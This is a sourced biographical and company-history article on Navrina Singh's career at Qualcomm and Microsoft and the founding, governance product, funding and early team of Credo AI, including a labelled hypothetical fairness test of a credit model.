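# The founding of Credo AI and Navrina Singh's career before it

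## Navrina Singh's work at Qualcomm and Microsoft

Credo AI is a US company that Navrina Singh founded in 2020. It sells subscription software that other organisations use to oversee the artificial intelligence they build, buy and use. Singh, its chief executive, explained the product in *Credo AI Founder Navrina Singh on Responsible AI*, a 2023 podcast from the venture capital firm Madrona in which one of the firm's investors interviewed her. The software starts with the rules that apply to a particular AI system, which may come from a law such as the EU's AI Act, a published standard or the customer's own policies. It turns them into a "policy pack", a set of tests for the system and process requirements for the people who run it. It then tests data, models and outputs against the pack and presents the results for people who do not read code, as risk dashboards for executives, disclosure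 reports for auditors and impact assessments for regulators. Its strongest markets in 2023 were financial services, insurance and human resources. *ECE alum Navrina Singh named to Time100 AI* (Crowley, 2025) lists Mastercard, McKinsey & Company and Northrop Grumman among its clients.

Singh's name for the whole discipline is AI governance, meaning the policies, rules, tests and assigned responsibilities by which an organisation directs how it develops, buys and uses AI. Responsible AI, as she uses the phrase, is the accountability side of this: showing who answers for a system and what they did to limit its harms. (She speaks of "very little harm", because she regards no harm at all as an aspiration for now.)

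Singh places Credo AI between two older families of software, MLOps and GRC. MLOps (machine-learning operations) covers the tools and practices that technical staff use to build, deploy and monitor machine-learning models. Singh argued that a compliance officer has great difficulty working out from these tools what tests a system went through or what the results mean. GRC (governance, risk and compliance) covers the corporate functions that keep track of rules, risks and controls, and the software they use. Credo AI takes evidence from the engineers' tools and puts it into a form that compliance staff can use. When the Mozilla Foundation announced in June 2020 that Singh was joining its board, it introduced Credo AI as an AI Fund company. AI Fund is a venture studio, an investor that helps create companies by providing early money, recruitment and technical help alongside the founders.

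### From chips to business development

Singh's background was in hardware. According to UW–Madison College of Engineering's *Navrina Singh* (2019), a profile for an alumni award, she earned an engineering degree from the College of Engineering in Pune, India, in 2001 and a master's in electrical and computer engineering from Wisconsin in 2003. She earned an MBA from the University of Southern California in 2013 while working at Qualcomm, the San Diego chipmaker. She told the college that she chose Wisconsin for its reputation in computer architecture, the design of processors and the systems around them, and because it offered her a full scholarship as a physics teaching assistant. In Wisconsin Alumni Association's *Meet 2026 Luminary Award Winner Navrina Singh MS'03*, she recalls that she "failed miserably" in her first year of teaching but won a Best Teaching Assistant award the next year.

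Well before she finished her master's degree, Singh was a research and development engineer at Qualcomm, where she worked on chip technology that let mobile phones send data wirelessly as well as voice. She emphasized this work in a 2016 TEDx talk, described in *A Microsoft Engineer Reinvents Herself* (McGirt, 2018). She told the audience that every time they sent a text message or posted on Facebook, "A part of me lives in your life." McGirt makes clear that she was one member of a team, but neither McGirt nor the college separates her contribution from her colleagues'. She later worked on health care, smart electricity grids and cars at Qualcomm. She also founded the company's Women in Science and Engineering group.

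By December 2011 she had moved from engineering to business development for Qualcomm's corporate research and development arm, according to the company's recruitment post of that month, *MEET OUR TEAM*. A much later biography, AI Speakers Agency's *Navrina Singh*, lists the full sequence of her posts: senior R&D engineer from 2004, then senior business development manager, senior product manager, and director of product management and head of innovation. The agency promotes speakers, so it is not the best source on her career, but its order of posts agrees with what Qualcomm published at the time.

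Accounts differ slightly on how long Singh stayed at Qualcomm. The Mozilla Foundation and the agency give twelve years, and the Wisconsin engineering college gives thirteen. In her own conference blurb, San Diego Startup Week's *Navrina Singh* (2016), she claimed "over 14 years of experience in mobile technology", which would reach back to 2002, before her master's degree. A start in 2003 or 2004 and a departure in 2016 fit most of these accounts.

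### ImpaQt, Qualcomm's internal incubator

Singh's last post at Qualcomm was head of ImpaQt, a programme that collected ideas from employees and gave the promising ones money, people and a path to customers. According to the Wisconsin college, Paul Jacobs, then chief executive, and Peggy Johnson, who ran global market development, chose her to lead the company's innovation programme. In an interview with Ellison (2016), *Qualcomm on Building an Internal Startup-Venture Capital Ecosystem*, Singh said that Jacobs had asked for the initiative in 2011 and that it officially opened in 2012. She reported to the chief technology officer, Matt Grob.

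Each cycle had three phases (ideation, review and prototyping) and generally took about nine months. Each year, before employees proposed ideas, the programme issued briefs in three areas where Qualcomm wanted something new. After the first year, Singh's team made the briefs much narrower. Rather than being asked for health-care ideas in general, employees might be asked to find a way to monitor pregnancies in India, where connectivity is limited, using about $100,000 and two people. Singh believed that tight constraints produced more usable answers.

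Anyone in the company could respond, and Singh's team chose which submissions to develop. According to *Innovation is not an "aha" moment!*, a post Singh wrote for Qualcomm in April 2015, the chosen inventors received access to subject-matter experts, market knowledge, sponsors, help with prototypes, and funds to commercialise the result. The employee who had the idea stayed with it throughout, and the team worked towards a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that a customer can use. If the product found a market, Qualcomm either scaled it up in-house or looked for an outside partner to sell it.

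Singh compared the arrangement to a venture investor with a portfolio of small start-ups. Its budget started at around $1 million and varied with the projects. Five people reported to her directly, and the team drew on a pool of 100 to 250 others, including business experts from elsewhere in Qualcomm, engineers on loan to build prototypes, and specialists from the outside organisations whose products were being worked on. Singh wanted to correct an engineering culture so absorbed in building that "we forget who the customer is". Neither her post nor Ellison's article mentions screening ideas for possible harm, which is relevant to her later work at Credo AI.

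Singh and Qualcomm both held up a surround-sound system for phones as a success. It began with Robert Dessert, a retail product manager at Qualcomm who cared about audio quality but was not one of its engineers. ImpaQt gave him a team of engineers, who built a demonstration and showed it to executives including Jacobs. Jacobs had them take it to Peter Chou, then chief executive of the Taiwanese phone maker HTC, whose phones, unusually, had two speakers facing the user. Chou wanted it on HTC's flagship phone by the following year. Ellison reports that the idea became working technology in eight months. The resulting product, Qualcomm Immersive Audio, shipped on the HTC One M9 in 2015.

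Qualcomm (2015) supports that much, writing in April, around the phone's release, that the technology "was born from the Qualcomm ImpaQt program". Qualcomm (2015) had announced in March that the phone combined Immersive Audio with technology from Dolby, so the M9's sound was not Qualcomm's work alone. TechRadar's reviewer liked the speakers but had yet to notice anything close to virtual surround sound when watching video (*HTC One M9 review*). An employee's idea could therefore go through ImpaQt and into a product on sale within a year or so, but it is much less certain whether buyers heard the difference.

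The dates also don't quite fit. According to Ellison, Singh said that ImpaQt delivered the HTC application and launched the robotics work in its first 18 months. ImpaQt opened in 2012, so that period ended by mid-2014, but the M9 came out in spring 2015. Perhaps "delivered" meant handed over to HTC, or perhaps she was counting from a later relaunch.

Singh said that when ImpaQt began, the dominant operating system for robots, the Robot Operating System (ROS), ran only on Intel's hardware. (Ellison misprints the name as ROPS.) Qualcomm studied how universities and start-ups developed robots, then worked with the Open Source Robotics Foundation to make ROS run on its own Snapdragon chips, which gave developers a choice of two suppliers. Singh added that Qualcomm had quickly gained ground on Intel in robotics, but Ellison gives no figures for this.

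### Virtual agents at Microsoft

According to the speakers' agency, Singh left for Microsoft in 2016. In October of that year, Qualcomm (2016) interviewed a member of a winning team from an inventors' contest, whom she had helped advise, and still gave Singh's title as head of ImpaQt. She therefore probably moved late in the year, unless the interview used the title she had held when she gave the advice.

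Microsoft recruited her, in the Wisconsin college's words, "to help monetize early AI technologies", which meant turning the company's AI work into products that customers would pay for. She then spent several years on conversational AI, particularly virtual agents for businesses. A virtual agent is a program that answers typed or spoken questions from customers or employees in ordinary language, doing part of a help desk's work. The agency's biography describes a subscription service for building such agents, which suggests that Microsoft's customers used it to make their own. The college, Crowley and the agency all mention the virtual agents, but none of them names the product or says how many companies bought it.

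On a panel at a *Fortune* conference in December 2018, Singh described a project with an online retailer that wanted to make buying easier for customers in India, as Moore (2018) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Empathy and Regulation*. Many of these customers could not read well, so the company built a speech-to-text function that let them talk to the site. It first worked to train the AI on dialects and cultures from across the country, because what people mean by a phrase depends partly on where they come from. Singh offered this as an example of building technology with empathy.

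Her titles at both companies differ from source to source.

| Date of source | Source | Title or post given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Qualcomm | Business Development, Qualcomm R&D |
| April 2015 | Qualcomm | Director, Product Management |
| March 2016 | Ellison | Head of innovation |
| 2016 | San Diego Startup Week | Head of Qualcomm Innovation and Director Product Management |
| October 2016 | Qualcomm | Head of Qualcomm ImpaQt |
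| October 2018 | McGirt | Principal lead for AI Product, Microsoft |
| December 2018 | Moore | Principal product lead of Microsoft AI |
| June 2020 | Mozilla Foundation | Former Director of Product Development for Artificial Intelligence, Microsoft |
| Undated, after 2020 | AI Speakers Agency | Former Director of Product Management (Microsoft Cloud & AI) |

Singh's different titles at Qualcomm are compatible, since she seems to have held a product-management rank while running the innovation programme. At Microsoft, two reporters called her a "principal" while she was in the job, while "director" appears only in biographies from after she left. "Principal" is therefore the safer title for 2018. A promotion in 2019 would make both titles correct, but no source reports one.

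### Her later recollections of AI risk

Singh has since traced her concern with AI risk to these two jobs. She told Madrona in 2023 that she had once run a team building robotics applications and had seen the robots working alongside a person in a manufacturing plant. The question of how to keep people safe around such machines, and how to control the machines when they "go unchecked", was "really an aha moment for me". When she moved on to cloud software, facial recognition and conversational AI at Microsoft, she found the same safety problem in digital systems that act on people's behalf and may not serve them. This led her to what she calls the oversight deficit, the gap between the engineers who build AI and the staff who should check it. She has also spoken of an encounter with "Baby X", a digital avatar, and of product teams that treated compliance as a hurdle that slowed release.

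Singh gave all of these accounts after she founded Credo AI, which sells a remedy for the problem she describes. They may still be accurate, but it is worth checking how far evidence from the time supports them.

Other evidence only partly supports Singh's account of the factory. She did not tell Madrona which employer she meant, but she placed the episode before her move to the cloud, which points to Qualcomm, where she led a robotics effort. In her 2016 interview with Ellison, however, she described that effort as a competition with Intel over chips and did not mention factories or safety. Ellison was asking about innovation programmes, so she may have had no occasion to bring up the episode.

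Accounts also differ on when Singh's interest in AI oversight began. She told Madrona that she began to look into the problem in earnest "six years ago", so in about 2017, when she was at Microsoft. The Wisconsin Alumni Association also says her questions about responsible AI took shape there. The Mozilla Foundation wrote in 2020 that she had been thinking critically about the social effects of AI and other new technologies for a decade, which would include her business-development years at Qualcomm. What Qualcomm published about her from 2011 to 2016 concerns wireless research and new products.

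Singh's public statements from 2016 to 2018 show her gradually turning to the ethics and regulation of AI. Her 2016 TEDx talk, according to McGirt, was about personal reinvention, and applied the steps an inventor takes to make a product to one's own life. By the *Fortune* panel of December 2018 she was speaking directly about the design and regulation of AI, and summed up what to keep in mind with the acronym FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The panellists agreed that laws were needed to check the growing power of bots and related technology. This is good evidence that Singh held views similar to her later ones at least a year before she had a company to promote.

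The panel is weaker evidence that her views grew out of particular things she had seen. A month earlier, Microsoft (2018) had published guidelines for the responsible development of chatbots and virtual assistants, her own line of work, and said that customers and partners often asked for such advice. A product lead in that business would have encountered the vocabulary of responsible AI in her normal work, regardless of what she had seen on a factory floor.

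## How Credo AI was founded and the problem it set out to solve

Before Credo AI, Singh co-founded a nonprofit called MERAT, the Marketplace for Ethical and Responsible AI Tools. It was meant to bring technology-minded corporations and start-ups together to build, test and deploy AI responsibly within the corporations' existing work. It also planned a "global ethical index", a benchmark for comparing organisations' ethical practices. These details come from Stackforce's *Navrina Singh*, a careers-site profile that appears to be copied from her CV. The Mozilla Foundation described the project more briefly in 2020 and said it had introduced Singh to Mozilla's work.

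Neither account mentions a finished index or names a company that took part. Singh says the project showed her that a product was missing. The plan for an index suggests why, because ranking organisations on their ethics requires a consistent way to measure what they do and evidence from inside each of them, and a marketplace that makes introductions provides neither.

Stackforce dates MERAT from January 2016 to January 2019, and the speakers' agency also gives 2016 as its start, though it misspells the name. The months are doubtful because Stackforce also lists Singh as starting at Microsoft in January 2016, nine months before its date for her leaving Qualcomm. "January" was probably filled in where only the year was given. If 2016 is right, MERAT is the earliest sign of her interest in responsible AI, about two years before the *Fortune* panel. But both biographies were written after she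 founded Credo AI, and Mozilla's earlier account gives no dates.

Singh usually dates the idea for the company later than that, though the year varies. Her remarks to Madrona point to 2017. In Decibel's *Credo AI*, a Q&A by a venture firm that had invested in the company, she said the inspiration "came in 2018", while she was building conversational AI at Microsoft and beginning to understand its scale. The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, a journalist's profile, instead connects the idea with her work at the World Economic Forum, where she studied emerging AI laws and impact assessments in the EU, Singapore and Canada and concluded that much of what technologists were building was "fundamentally wrong". Stackforce dates her seat on one of the Forum's AI councils to 2017 and 2018.

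These could all be stages in one gradual change of mind. In a 2025 podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, Singh similarly attributed the company's founding to many small problems she had seen, not a single moment.

### AI Fund and the first months

Singh says AI Fund approached her. Its founder, Andrew Ng, had earlier co-founded the Google Brain research group and served as chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. The *AI Fund* page on Ng's website describes the studio as a "minor co-founder" that works with entrepreneurs who already know an industry well.

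Ng (2023), in *Building Responsible AI Startups*, explained that the studio AI Fund usually starts with an idea, checks that the technology is feasible and that a market exists, and recruits a chief executive. The executive and the studio then spend three months building a prototype and interviewing possible customers. About a third of projects end there. AI Fund invests in the rest, which hire executives, build a first product and then raise more money. Ng's example was Bearing AI, whose software shows ships' captains how to arrive on time with less fuel. The Japanese company Mitsui suggested the idea, and AI Fund then found someone to run the business.

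Credo AI may not have followed this order. Singh had been working on the problem for some time, so she probably brought much of the idea with her. Ng was also describing the process as it stood in 2023, and AI Fund's *Credo AI* page gives the company's founding year as 2020. The page does not explain how AI Fund and Singh developed the idea.

By Singh's account, the company incorporated on 28 February 2020. *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh, Founder and CEO, Credo AI* (Singh, 2022) gives the date as March 2020. She wrote the testimony for a hearing of the House science committee's research and technology subcommittee on 29 September 2022 and repeated the March date aloud, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. Her interview with Madrona also suggests March, because she said the company would celebrate its third anniversary "next week" and her references to current events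 place the conversation in March 2023. The two dates need not conflict, since a founder may not count a company as started until some weeks after it incorporates.

At the hearing, Singh gave a more personal motive than the ones she has given investors. She said that as a girl in India who wanted to be an engineer, she had struggled because of her gender, and that unchecked algorithms might build the same limits into software. She called this the main reason she founded the company. Her account of the company's origin therefore varies with the audience, though this version doesn't contradict her stories about robots and chatbots.

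Credo AI was about three months old when Singh joined the board of the Mozilla Foundation, which had been looking for directors who knew about AI, in June 2020. The foundation's announcement gave one of the earliest public descriptions of the company, calling it "an AI Fund company focused on auditing and governing Machine Learning". In her own post for the foundation, Singh asked how people could build technology that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and check the values and biases they bring to it. Neither text describes a product. The word "auditing" suggests an examiner with some independence from the organisation being examined, but Credo AI went on to sell mostly a tool that organisations use on themselves.

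### The argument for the company

Singh explained her reasoning most fully in a company manifesto, *Build Better Futures with Ethical AI* (Singh, 2022). It begins with the problem that engineers train machine-learning systems to do well on a narrow target, but the systems then operate in a society where many other things matter. A trading algorithm that maximises returns can lose everything because of a quirk in the market, and a parole algorithm that minimises reoffending can deny release to people who deserve it. Singh told Decibel that most humans, by contrast, try to weigh many variables, including the greater good.

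This is generous to humans, since a loan officer on commission can be narrow too. Her argument is stronger on scale, because an algorithm's narrowness affects every applicant, not just those one officer sees. Another witness at the 2022 hearing, Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, identified a further problem, which is that a target can be wrong in itself as well as too narrow. He said that software courts use to predict whether a person will commit another crime in fact predicts whether that person will be arrested and convicted again. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record, he warned that anyone who overlooks the difference can create a feedback loop and make things worse without noticing.

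The manifesto next describes an oversight deficit. Data scientists, compliance officers, designers, executives and other staff have a stake in an AI system, but according to the manifesto they have "no common vocabulary" for weighing its risks and benefits. Engineers make the important design decisions without people whose expertise is needed. Those who are present improvise or ignore the problem, and compliance staff then review systems by hand, which can take months or years. Singh told The Innovator that the people who oversee compliance lack expertise in AI, and that the technical people do not understand the risk framework.

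In her testimony, Singh used two ways of measuring bias to explain why better testing by engineers might not solve this. *Parity of performance* means that a system works equally well for every group, as when a face-recognition system detects Black women's faces as accurately as white men's. *Parity of outcomes* means that a system gives a benefit to each group at a similar rate, as when a hiring tool recommends women about as often as men. Singh argued that performance is the right measure for software that looks for tumours in scans, and that nobody should object if it finds breast cancer far more often in women. For software that decides who gets a loan, she was concerned with outcomes. An engineer can therefore run a good test and still not learn whether the system is fair for its purpose, because choosing the right test takes knowledge of the law, the business and the people affected.

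Singh concluded from this that organisations lack a shared record of a system's purpose, the requirements it must meet, its test results and who is accountable for it. In its launch announcement, published by AIwire as *Credo AI Emerges from Stealth to Help Organizations Build Ethical AI* (2021), Credo AI promised such an "auditable record", covering the decisions behind a system's creation, testing, deployment and monitoring.

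The examples in her testimony support only part of this argument. In one, a system gave a woman a much lower credit limit than her husband, although they shared an address and a household income. In the other, a hiring system trained mainly on men's résumés ranked a résumé lower if it contained the word "Women's". Both show that AI systems built to meet a commercial target can do harm, but not that poor communication between engineers and compliance staff caused it. An ordinary technical test for bias might have caught the résumé problem. A record can prevent harm only if someone with authority reads it and is willing to delay or change a product.

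### Why MLOps tools were not enough

By the time Singh was selling her product, many companies already had MLOps software. She told Madrona that these tools were "fantastic" for developers, and that many of their makers were adding more extensive tests for fairness, security and reliability. But she still objected that compliance staff could not follow the results. A compliance officer can't learn from a fairness score why the engineers chose that measure, which rule it relates to or who accepted the result.

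Singh's product also covers work that happens outside the engineers' tools. For example, a senior manager may be required to approve a system before launch, and testing the model will not show whether the manager did so. A buyer's own MLOps tools are also of limited help with a model that the buyer did not build. Singh said that government agencies and their partners buy many AI systems from other companies and may have little insight into how these systems work.

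An MLOps company could still do the same job by adding plain-language reports and approval steps, and a maker of GRC software could do it by adding tests for AI models. The Innovator named competitors of both kinds, including Microsoft in MLOps and ServiceNow in GRC. Singh replied that only Credo AI did the work of both. Her claim was about the products on the market at the time, and a rival could make it outdated by releasing a new one.

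### A worked example: a credit model

Singh told Madrona that banks were using Credo AI for credit underwriting, the decision about whom to lend to. The example below uses a hypothetical customer and invented figures to show how her three stages would apply to an underwriting model.

In the first stage, the lender's compliance, legal and technical staff agree on the model's requirements and put them into a policy pack. Suppose the lender adopts two technical requirements. The model's accuracy must not differ by more than two percentage points between groups, and each group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. As a process requirement, the head of lending must also approve the model in writing before launch.

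In the second stage, the lender tests the model against the pack. Credo AI's open-source tool for this, Lens, assesses models and datasets against a pack's requirements. The lender runs the model on past borrowers from two groups, whose repayment records it already has.

| Invented test result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 850 | 650 |
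| Borrowers the model would approve | 850 | 650 |
| Wrong predictions | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate | 85% | 65% |

The model passes the first requirement, since it is equally accurate for both groups. It fails the second, because 65% is only about 76% of 85%. An engineer who tested only accuracy would have reported that the model was fair. To meet the second requirement, the model would have to approve at least 30 more people in Group B, some of whom might not repay. The lender's managers and lawyers would have to decide whether to accept that risk, since testing can't settle it.

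The third stage presents the evidence in a different form for each audience. Executives see on a dashboard that the model has failed a requirement and cannot launch yet. Auditors receive a report with the tests, the data and the names of the people responsible. A regulator receives an impact assessment explaining who might be harmed and what the lender has done about it. If the head of lending decides to launch anyway, the record shows who made that decision and what they knew.

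Singh insisted that a company should not do this only once. She said in 2023 that most of the coming regulations would require an audit at least once a year, and some every quarter. A lender would keep testing the model while it is in use, because its applicants and the economy change.

### Who decides what "good" means

The choice of requirements is also where the idea is most open to criticism. When the company launched, Axios' *A startup wants to build ethical AI from the ground up* (2021) pointed out that "good" is difficult to define. Singh agreed that "it means so many different things to everybody". She later told Congress that there is no single definition of fairness and that lawmakers should consult the organisation building a system about acceptable measures of performance.

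She is right that the proper measure depends on the use, but this gives the customer considerable power over its own result. In the lending example, the lender chose the 80% threshold, and the same model would have passed if it had chosen 75%.

Singh told Madrona that many of the enterprises she worked with were "self-assessing" against policies they had written themselves. For some uses Credo AI obtained independent reference data from outside vendors, but it tested against the customer's own data when the customer mainly wanted consistent governance or compliance. Singh said such customers were "not looking for that independent check". This is a reasonable service for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. It gives much less assurance to a person whose loan application the model has rejected, who had no say in the threshold or the data and may never see the results. Singh has called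 Credo AI an "independent third party", but that description fits poorly when the customer has chosen both the threshold and the data.

In partial reply, Singh told The Innovator that Credo AI compares a customer's practice with laws, standards and established ethical principles to find the gaps. This limits what a customer can decide for itself, but only as far as the rules are specific. In her testimony, Singh complained that many new regulations required AI to be "fair" or "transparent" without clear standards for either. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for instance, required employers to have a bias audit before using such a tool. Yet before the law took effect, Singh told The Innovator that no legally recognised independent bias audit existed. Credo AI could help an employer prepare, but it could not supply an official standard.

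The rest of her reply is that a customer can give its record to auditors, regulators or the public. An outsider who has the record can question a weak threshold as well as a failed test. Ng has argued for more of this kind of scrutiny. In *Making AI Fair, Accountable, and Reliable*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he described regional banks that buy credit-scoring systems without the expertise to evaluate them and may end up charging minority borrowers unfairly high interest. He wanted independent parties to audit AI systems using an established procedure and criteria agreed with vendors beforehand. He praised Credo AI's tools in the same letter and disclosed that AI Fund had a stake in the company.

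A company's own staff can audit a system before launch, with full access to its data and design, and can have it changed. An outside auditor usually sees less but can ask questions that the company would prefer to avoid. Credo AI's software can help with both kinds of audit, because an auditor works faster from a good record than from scattered files. But the software cannot make an audit independent if the customer decides what goes into the record and who may read it.

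Singh partly conceded this in her testimony. She told Congress that many organisations were reluctant to publish results about their AI systems because they did not know how these compared with their competitors' results, or whether outsiders would consider them good or bad. She therefore asked lawmakers to require organisations to disclose how they buy, develop and use AI. Once enough of them had reported, she argued, regulators could compare results and develop enforceable standards. Credo AI would profit from such a law, since it sells software that produces the reports. But the proposal addresses the weakness in self-assessment, because companies could no longer keep embarrassing results to themselves.

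## The early team, investors and advisers

Singh had managed products for much of her career. Eli Chen, Credo AI's first chief technology officer, was responsible for its engineering. He had mostly built software for very large audiences. According to *Eli Chen*, a staff biography from AI Fund, he was an early engineer at iGware, a cloud-computing company whose technology reached hundreds of millions of Nintendo devices within a few months. He then became one of the first engineers on Netflix's streaming team. According to *Eli Chen*, a profile by the venture firm BootstrapLabs, he joined Netflix in 2009 and led the team that built its streaming application for smart televisions and games consoles.

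At Twitter, Chen managed the engineers behind Cards, which put interactive content into users' timelines. In 2014 he co-founded a home-security company, TITE. UJET, which makes customer-support software, bought TITE in 2016, and Chen was UJET's chief technology officer until 2019.

None of these jobs was mainly about machine learning, though Chen told Decibel that Netflix and Twitter both adopted it early. He recalled the $1 million prize Netflix offered for an algorithm that would improve its recommendations by 10%. He said that the new models worked well, but that customers also learned their viewing data could reveal things like their sexual orientation, and Netflix ended the programme over privacy concerns. He seems to have been on the streaming side of the company at the time, since neither biography mentions work on recommendations.

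His most relevant experience came in 2019, when he left UJET to start veriph.ai, which made tools for explaining and testing neural networks. A neural network computes its answers using a great many learned numbers, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them why it rejected a particular loan application. An explanation tool estimates which parts of the application mattered most, while a testing tool might change an irrelevant detail to check that the answer stays the same.

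This is close to the second stage of Credo AI's product, in which a customer tests a model against a policy pack, so Chen probably joined with a good idea of how to test models as well as experience running large systems. AI Fund credits him with developing Credo AI's platform for human oversight and mentions patents on streaming media and on assessing AI models. It is unclear which parts of the platform he designed himself, or whether Credo AI used anything veriph.ai had built.

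### Founder or co-founder

The October 2021 launch announcement, published by AIwire, credits both Singh and Chen with founding the company, then calls Singh "founder and CEO" in the next paragraph. Decibel called the pair "the founders" in its Q&A, and AI Business' *Credo AI raises $5.5m to build ethical AI governance platform* called Singh a co-founder.

In her June 2020 post for Mozilla, Singh had called herself "a first time co-founder of Credo.ai", evidently not counting MERAT. The Mozilla Foundation also introduced her as a co-founder. But neither text mentions Chen, and the other co-founder could have been AI Fund, which was a "minor co-founder". The 2020 statements are therefore weak evidence of when Chen joined.

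The title "Founder" was also in use before the launch. In September 2021, Singh signed Credo AI's (2021) comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, as "Founder and CEO". Axios used the same title a month later. Singh (2023) used it again in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, which she prepared for a Senate forum on AI, and it was on the company's website in September 2026. But an undated biography of Chen published by Credo AI calls him "CTO and Cofounder".

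In April 2025, AI Fund listed Singh and Chen as co-founders on its page about Credo AI. By October 2025, it listed only Singh, as "CEO & Founder", although its biography of Chen still describes him as a co-founder of Credo AI.

The two titles don't strictly conflict, because a co-founder is also a founder. Chen's claim to be the other founder is well supported, since Credo AI called him a co-founder when it launched and none of the later biographies of Singh contradicts this.

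Chen moved to AI Fund in 2025. The Org's *Eli Chen*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists him as principal technical architect there from June 2025, while AI Fund calls him a technology partner. The directory is the only source for the month. June fits the change in AI Fund's listing, but websites are often months out of date. The directory doesn't give the date he left Credo AI, which may have been earlier. At AI Fund he helps founders build first products quickly. He estimates that a simple first product that once cost hundreds of thousands of dollars might now cost $100 with the help of AI.

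### From private testing to public launch

Credo AI spent its first year and a half in "stealth", meaning that it worked without publicity, although Mozilla publicly named it in June 2020. In its September 2021 comments to NIST, the company said that over the previous 18 months, a period going back to its founding in March 2020, it had worked with more than 120 organisations, including large companies, nonprofits, regulators and universities. The stated purpose was to "gather insights around the governance of AI", which could cover anything from an interview to a trial of the software, so the figure is not a count of customers.

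Chen told Decibel that the product went into beta in 2021 and that many of the world's largest companies were already using it by the launch. The company came out of stealth with a story in Axios on 19 October 2021, followed by the announcement on 20 October. It said its first customers included one of the largest cloud providers, a global financial-services company and one of the largest defence contractors, but did not name them. Outsiders could not check how much these customers used the software or what they paid.

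The October launch mainly introduced the company to the public, since the platform did not become generally available until about six months later, in April 2022 (Singh, 2022, *Credo AI Announces $12.8M Series A Funding Round for Responsible AI*). The company also released Lens as open-source software in April.

Quild, a start-up newsletter, reported that Credo AI had 13 employees and had grown 2.6 times in a year, which implies about five employees a year earlier. The issue is undated, but it must date from 2021 or later because the company was founded in early 2020 and the growth figure covers a full year. The headcount may not be exact, since the newsletter also wrongly says that Singh's MBA is from Wisconsin rather than the University of Southern California.

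### The money

Credo AI has announced three sums of money. It also received a further investment, in 2023, whose size nobody has published.

| Date | Amount | Investors | Running total of known sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2021 | $5.5 million | Decibel, AI Fund, Village Global | $5.5 million |
| May 2022 | $12.8 million | Sands Capital (lead), Decibel, AI Fund | $18.3 million |
| May 2023 | Not disclosed | Booz Allen Ventures | $18.3 million |
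| July 2024 | $21 million | CrimsoNox Capital, Mozilla Ventures, FPV Ventures, with Sands Capital, Decibel, Booz Allen Hamilton and AI Fund | $39.3 million |

Credo AI had raised a total of $5.5m by its launch, according to the launch announcement. AI Business wrote that the company had emerged from stealth "to raise $5.5m", which makes the sum sound like a single new round. AI Business also reported that Decibel's founder, Jon Sakoda, joined Credo AI's board as part of Decibel's investment.

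The 2022 round was a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round after seed funding. Singh said the money would pay for work on the platform and the open-source tests, and for helping customers respond to new regulation. Decibel and AI Fund invested again. Village Global was not among the investors named in 2022 or 2024, though it may still hold its original shares.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works mainly for the US government, invested through its $100 million venture fund. The firm said in *Booz Allen Selects Credo AI to Deliver Responsible AI Solutions* that it would also build Credo AI's software into its work for federal clients and use the policy packs to apply agencies' rules on AI. Washington Technology reported in *Booz Allen invests in 'responsible' AI company* (2023) that the terms were not disclosed.

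When Credo AI announced the $21 million in July 2024, it put its total funding at $41.3 million. The three known sums come to $39.3 million, leaving $2 million unexplained. Rounding could account for only about $650,000 of that, even if the company rounded the $21 million to the nearest million and the other figures to the nearest hundred thousand.

Booz Allen's investment is the most obvious explanation for the gap. It came between the second and third announced sums, and the 2024 announcement names the firm as an existing investor. An investment of $2 million would be only 2% of Booz Allen's venture fund. But neither company has confirmed an amount, and Credo AI could have taken other money between rounds without announcing it. Booz Allen's 2023 investment could also be part of the $21 million, in which case it wouldn't explain the gap. SiliconANGLE's *Credo AI raises $21M to help enterprises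 deploy AI safely and responsibly* repeats the total without explaining it. The 2024 round appears to be Credo AI's latest.

Some of the investors had other ties to the company. The 2024 announcement lists Booz Allen as both a customer and an investor, so its business is weaker evidence of demand than, for example, Mastercard's. Mozilla Ventures is the Mozilla group's investment fund, and Singh had joined the board of the group's foundation in 2020. The announcement does not mention her role there, and it is unclear whether she was still a director when the fund invested.

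Credo AI said in 2024 that it had tripled its revenue and staff, but SiliconANGLE noted that the company would not give more detail. Without starting figures, these claims suggest growth but give little idea of the company's size. Credo AI named three new managers: Mike Rogers for revenue, Jessica Amato for personnel and Benjamin Zamora for engineering.

### Early hires and advisers

The NIST comments are the best record of the team before the launch, because four people signed them: Singh; Ian Eisenberg, senior data scientist; Susannah Shattuck, head of product; and Alan Davidson, adviser on technology policy. Chen did not sign them.

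Eisenberg was a cognitive neuroscientist who had moved into machine learning after his doctorate. At first he and Amin Rasekh were the whole data science team, which concentrated on Lens. He had become interested in AI governance because of existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Most of the companies and policymakers he dealt with worried about fairness instead, often because they feared bad publicity. The company did not specifically set out to reduce existential risk, but Eisenberg thought that getting companies to build fairness into their systems was a first step towards building in values that are harder to define. He later led the company's research on AI governance. Shattuck was still head of product when SiliconANGLE interviewed her in 2024.

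In their comments to NIST, the four argued that existing assessments of AI neglected several sources of risk, including who is on the team that builds a system, where its data came from and whether the team commits to its evaluation standards in advance. Committing in advance would help with the problem of customers who set their own tests. If the hypothetical lender commits to an 80% threshold before it tests the model, it can't quietly drop to 75% after the model fails. It could still choose a lenient threshold at the start, however, and the four largely left that problem to regulators and standards bodies.

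The signatories also described a dilemma for those regulators: a general rule may last for years but change little, while a specific one can soon be out of date or hold back useful work. They proposed that outside governance organisations, which see many companies put a policy into practice, could help governments learn which policies work. The proposal served Credo AI's interests, since the company was well placed to become one of these organisations, but a regulator that sees only its own cases would still have reason to want the information.

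Davidson is the only person the company clearly identified as an outside adviser in this period. He had worked at Mozilla, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Alan Davidson*. Fox News reported that in January 2022 he became assistant secretary of commerce and head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Credo AI's *Alan Davidson* now lists him as a "Past Policy Advisor" but doesn't give the dates of the role, which he presumably gave up by the time he took office.

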